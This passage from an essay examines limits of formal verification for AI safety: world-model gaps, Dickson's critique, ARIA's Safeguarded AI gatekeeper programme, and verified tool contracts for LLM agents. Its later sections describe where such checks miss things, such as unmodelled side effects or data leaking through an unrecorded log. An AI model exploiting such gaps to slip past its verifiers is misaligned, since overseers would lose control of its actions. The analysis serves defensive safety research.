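Smith's best example of side effects is a contract for a refrigerator. The buyer specifies the temperature, volume, power consumption and price, but also relies on hundreds of properties that nobody would think to write down, such as the refrigerator not throwing projectiles when someone opens the door. A supplier who shares the buyer's common sense will respect those properties too, but a formal verifier checks only the ones in the specification.

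He also claimed that there was no theory of the relation between model and world, which was an overstatement, or soon became one. A year later, Lifschitz published a definition of a sound operator that states exactly how an action's description must match the action, and Lützow and colleagues can estimate how often new measurements will stay within a model's predictions. But Smith was right that showing that a particular model meets such a condition takes evidence about the world.

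The philosopher James Fetzer made a related argument about computers in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). A proof is about a program as a mathematical object, but running the program is a physical process, and the hardware may not behave as the proof's axioms assume. In *Program and Code*, Hähnle calls the mathematical object the "program" and what runs the "code", and uses this distinction to reject a well-known claim that verification is impossible. One can prove things about the program, much as Abdulaziz and Lammich proved things about operators, without proving anything about the code.

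The gap between program and code is often small in practice because manufacturers design chips to behave as the axioms describe, whereas nobody designs a kitchen to match a robot's domain model. The match is imperfect even for chips, and Dalrymple and colleagues cite attacks on formally verified systems that exploited physical properties of the hardware.

### DNA, drones and Mars landers

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) applies the objection to guaranteed safe AI. One of its comparisons is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to show that certain internal flaws would not make the lander's software fail, but they had no proof that the lander would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis that Dickson cites attributes about 20% of the total failure risk to software, so perfect software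 would still leave about 80% of that risk.

Three of his arguments correspond to assumptions of Lifschitz's theorem. Models of bodies, minds and societies are too rough, so the descriptions of actions will be unsound. Complete data about the starting conditions is unavailable, so the initial description will be false or incomplete. And a buyer cannot easily tell whether the machine being sold is the one in the proof, so the proof may be about different actions from those the machine actually performs.

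Much of the dispute is about machines that synthesise DNA. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating it inside a human body over several years. A leading simulation from 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* estimates that such proofs would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

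A commenter on Dickson's essay replied that he was attacking a proposal nobody had made. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest machines that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens, and a machine can meet that requirement by comparing each order with a list. The reply is fair for this narrow proposal, but the same paper also sketches an AI that verifies, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful use stays below a bound, with the relationship between molecular structure and disease as the world model. Dickson's objection applies to that version. The narrow proposal doesn't depend on the missing biology, but it also doesn't guarantee that nothing the machine makes is dangerous, because a harmful sequence that is not on the list will pass.

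Dickson also predicted in 2024 that AI would help with proofs but would do little for modelling until it was too late. This argument is his most open to doubt, because AI has since advanced faster than even some funders of this research expected.

### What the replies can protect

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the complaint that the world is too complex to model, and they offer several answers. One is to make the model conservative, which works for an omitted effect but also forbids some harmless plans. A modeler could even try to cover effects outside the vocabulary by adding a fluent for unspecified harm and allowing every action to cause it. But the planner could then use no action until someone exempted it, and exempting delete(a) would again leave its effects outside the vocabulary uncovered.

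Another answer is to include the chance that the model is wrong. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, given that it has been right so far, a plan of n steps that provably meets its specification will meet it in the world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε at one in a thousand, the bound is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000. To guarantee 99% over 1,000 steps, ε can be no more than about one in 100,000, and a claim that it is that small needs evidence. But unlike a list of suspected effects, ε can include wrong predictions whose cause nobody has imagined.

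However, the formula bounds only the probability that the *specification* holds. If the model predicts the files perfectly, ε is 0 and the guaranteed probability that no file is lost is 100%, even on the computer where the payroll program stops.

The third answer is to limit where the system operates or for how long. The specification can require that the AI never leave the conditions in which the model is known to be accurate, and a deployment can end after a fixed period unless a new verification succeeds. Dalrymple and colleagues also describe an AI that interacts only with a theorem prover and adds to a library of proved facts. Like a short list of narrow action routines, these limits can protect things nobody has named. If the system runs on an isolated computer that holds nothing except the two files, no deletion can stop a payroll program elsewhere. That the computer is isolated is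 still a claim about the world, but people can inspect a short list of connections more easily than they can list everything a connected system might affect.

The most general defense of these proposals is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so regulators and outsiders can challenge them. Inspecting the model can uncover both kinds of unmodeled effect if the inspector has the relevant knowledge. It works well for finding a false statement, such as an incorrect record that file a has a copy. A missing fluent is harder to notice, but someone from the payroll office who sees that all four fluents are about files might ask what else uses those files.

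Tests also rely on assumptions, but different ones. A trial on a duplicate computer, for example, does not require anyone to have listed the payroll program beforehand. Smith therefore regarded a proof as added insurance, not a substitute for experience in the real setting. He made an exception for simulations, which test a program only against another model. Dalrymple and colleagues want both proofs and tests, so they disagree with him mostly about how much proofs can contribute.

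One argument in these proposals is that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity would show that accurate world models are possible. This is plausible for the danger their proponents mainly have in mind, where the harm is part of the plan, because the AI must then predict the harm. The argument is weaker for side effects. A system can delete files with perfect reliability even if it has no information about payroll. Success at a task is evidence of an accurate model of whatever the task depends on, but side effects often involve things the task doesn't depend on.

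### From power grids to firewalls

ARIA, a British government research agency, is spending £59 million on a programme based on these ideas. Dalrymple launched it, and its original aim was to show that AI could work under mathematical guarantees in fields such as energy supply. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

The programme has since changed direction. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says he cancelled a plan to fund specialised machine learning because he now expected general AI models to acquire most of the necessary abilities by themselves. The £18 million set aside for that work went into software tools for modelling and proof. Ammann, who has succeeded Dalrymple as director, judges in the programme's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that timely international agreement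 on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme is due to end in 2027.

According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency has also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and is putting £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall. ARIA invited adversarial evaluation too, which is valuable because an attacker has no reason to stay within the defender's model.

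ARIA's stated reasons for the change are the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyber defence. It does not cite the difficulty of modelling the physical world, so the change is not evidence for Dickson's view. But it means the new demonstrations will come mainly from software and hardware, where people wrote the rules and can often change the system to fit the model. Ammann points to a good precedent in this area, the American military research programme HACMS, whose verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

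As AI takes over the search for proofs, she expects trust to concentrate "into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The programme therefore funds tools that help people uncover hidden assumptions. She also accepts a version of Dickson's point about the machine on the table, because people who receive a proof need good reason to believe it is about the system they have.

Interviewing people is a more ordinary way to find missing vocabulary. According to ARIA, the team on one of the earlier projects, about drug supply chains, interviewed more than 80 people who work in them and also built mathematical models. Similarly, talking to the payroll office would have improved the file model more than proving any theorem about its four fluents.

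### Tool calls with preconditions and effects

Developers already apply a smaller version of the idea to AI agents by giving each tool a contract that states when the agent may call it and what must be true afterwards. For software that calls a language model, *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) grades constraints by how strongly the program enforces them. A "prompt-only" constraint is an instruction to the language model, and nothing checks that the model follows it. For a "code-checked" constraint, the program tests a value and rejects or repairs it if it fails. The language model cannot violate a "capability-bound" constraint because it lacks the means, for instance because the program never offers it the tool it would need.

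Contracts on tools belong mostly to the middle grade. *ToolGate* (2026) keeps a symbolic state S, which is a record of what the agent's software takes to be true, and checks each call against it. For a tool that lists the files in a folder, the contract has three parts:

- The precondition is that the current folder exists in the file system recorded in S.
- The postcondition is that the tool's answer matches the contents recorded for that folder.
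- The update adds the answer to S as the latest listing and leaves the rest of S as it was.

The software makes the update only if both conditions hold. If another user has added a file to the folder since the software recorded its contents, the tool's answer differs from the record and the postcondition fails, which reveals the mismatch. To this extent, the contract also works as an execution monitor.

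The update includes the persistence rule, since anything it does not list stays in S. This is harmless for a tool that only reads. A deletion contract written the same way would behave like the operator delete(f). Its precondition could require that a copy exists, its postcondition could require the tool to report success, and its update would remove the file from S. On a disk where the copy folder is mirrored, deleting the file would also delete the copy. Both conditions would hold, but S would still contain the copy. The check depends on the tool's answer being true and complete, and on the update listing every change.

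*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) allows for more than one outcome. Each tool has an execution routine, which does the work, and a transition relation D(i, s, s′), which is true if the state s′ is a permitted result of calling the tool with input i in state s. A developer can restrict any tool with a precondition Pre:

D′(i, s, s′) = Pre(i, s) ∧ D(i, s, s′)

The routine stays the same, but the software runs it only if Pre holds. In one example, a tool that settles a contract has the contract's goal as its precondition, so the contract can't be settled until the goal is met.

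The description of a tool that discloses data to a recipient is a deliberate over-approximation. It includes states before the disclosure and states after some or all of the data has reached the recipient, whether or not the delivery eventually succeeds. This avoids the file model's mistake of assuming that its copy command always worked. The rules must also hold in the intermediate states while a tool runs, which Lifschitz's theorem does not cover.

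The proof applies to the real tool only if the routine never produces a result that D excludes. If the disclosure tool also writes the data to a log that others can read, and the state has no entry for that log, the data can leak even though the recorded states satisfy every rule.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* also lets a tool consult an "expert", which can be a language model, and store the verdict in the state. A contract can then depend on things that are hard to formalise, such as whether a piece of work is good enough. If a payment requires a recorded verdict of "satisfactory", one can prove that no payment happens without that record. But if the expert wrongly judges the work satisfactory, the proof still holds and the contract allows payment for inadequate work.
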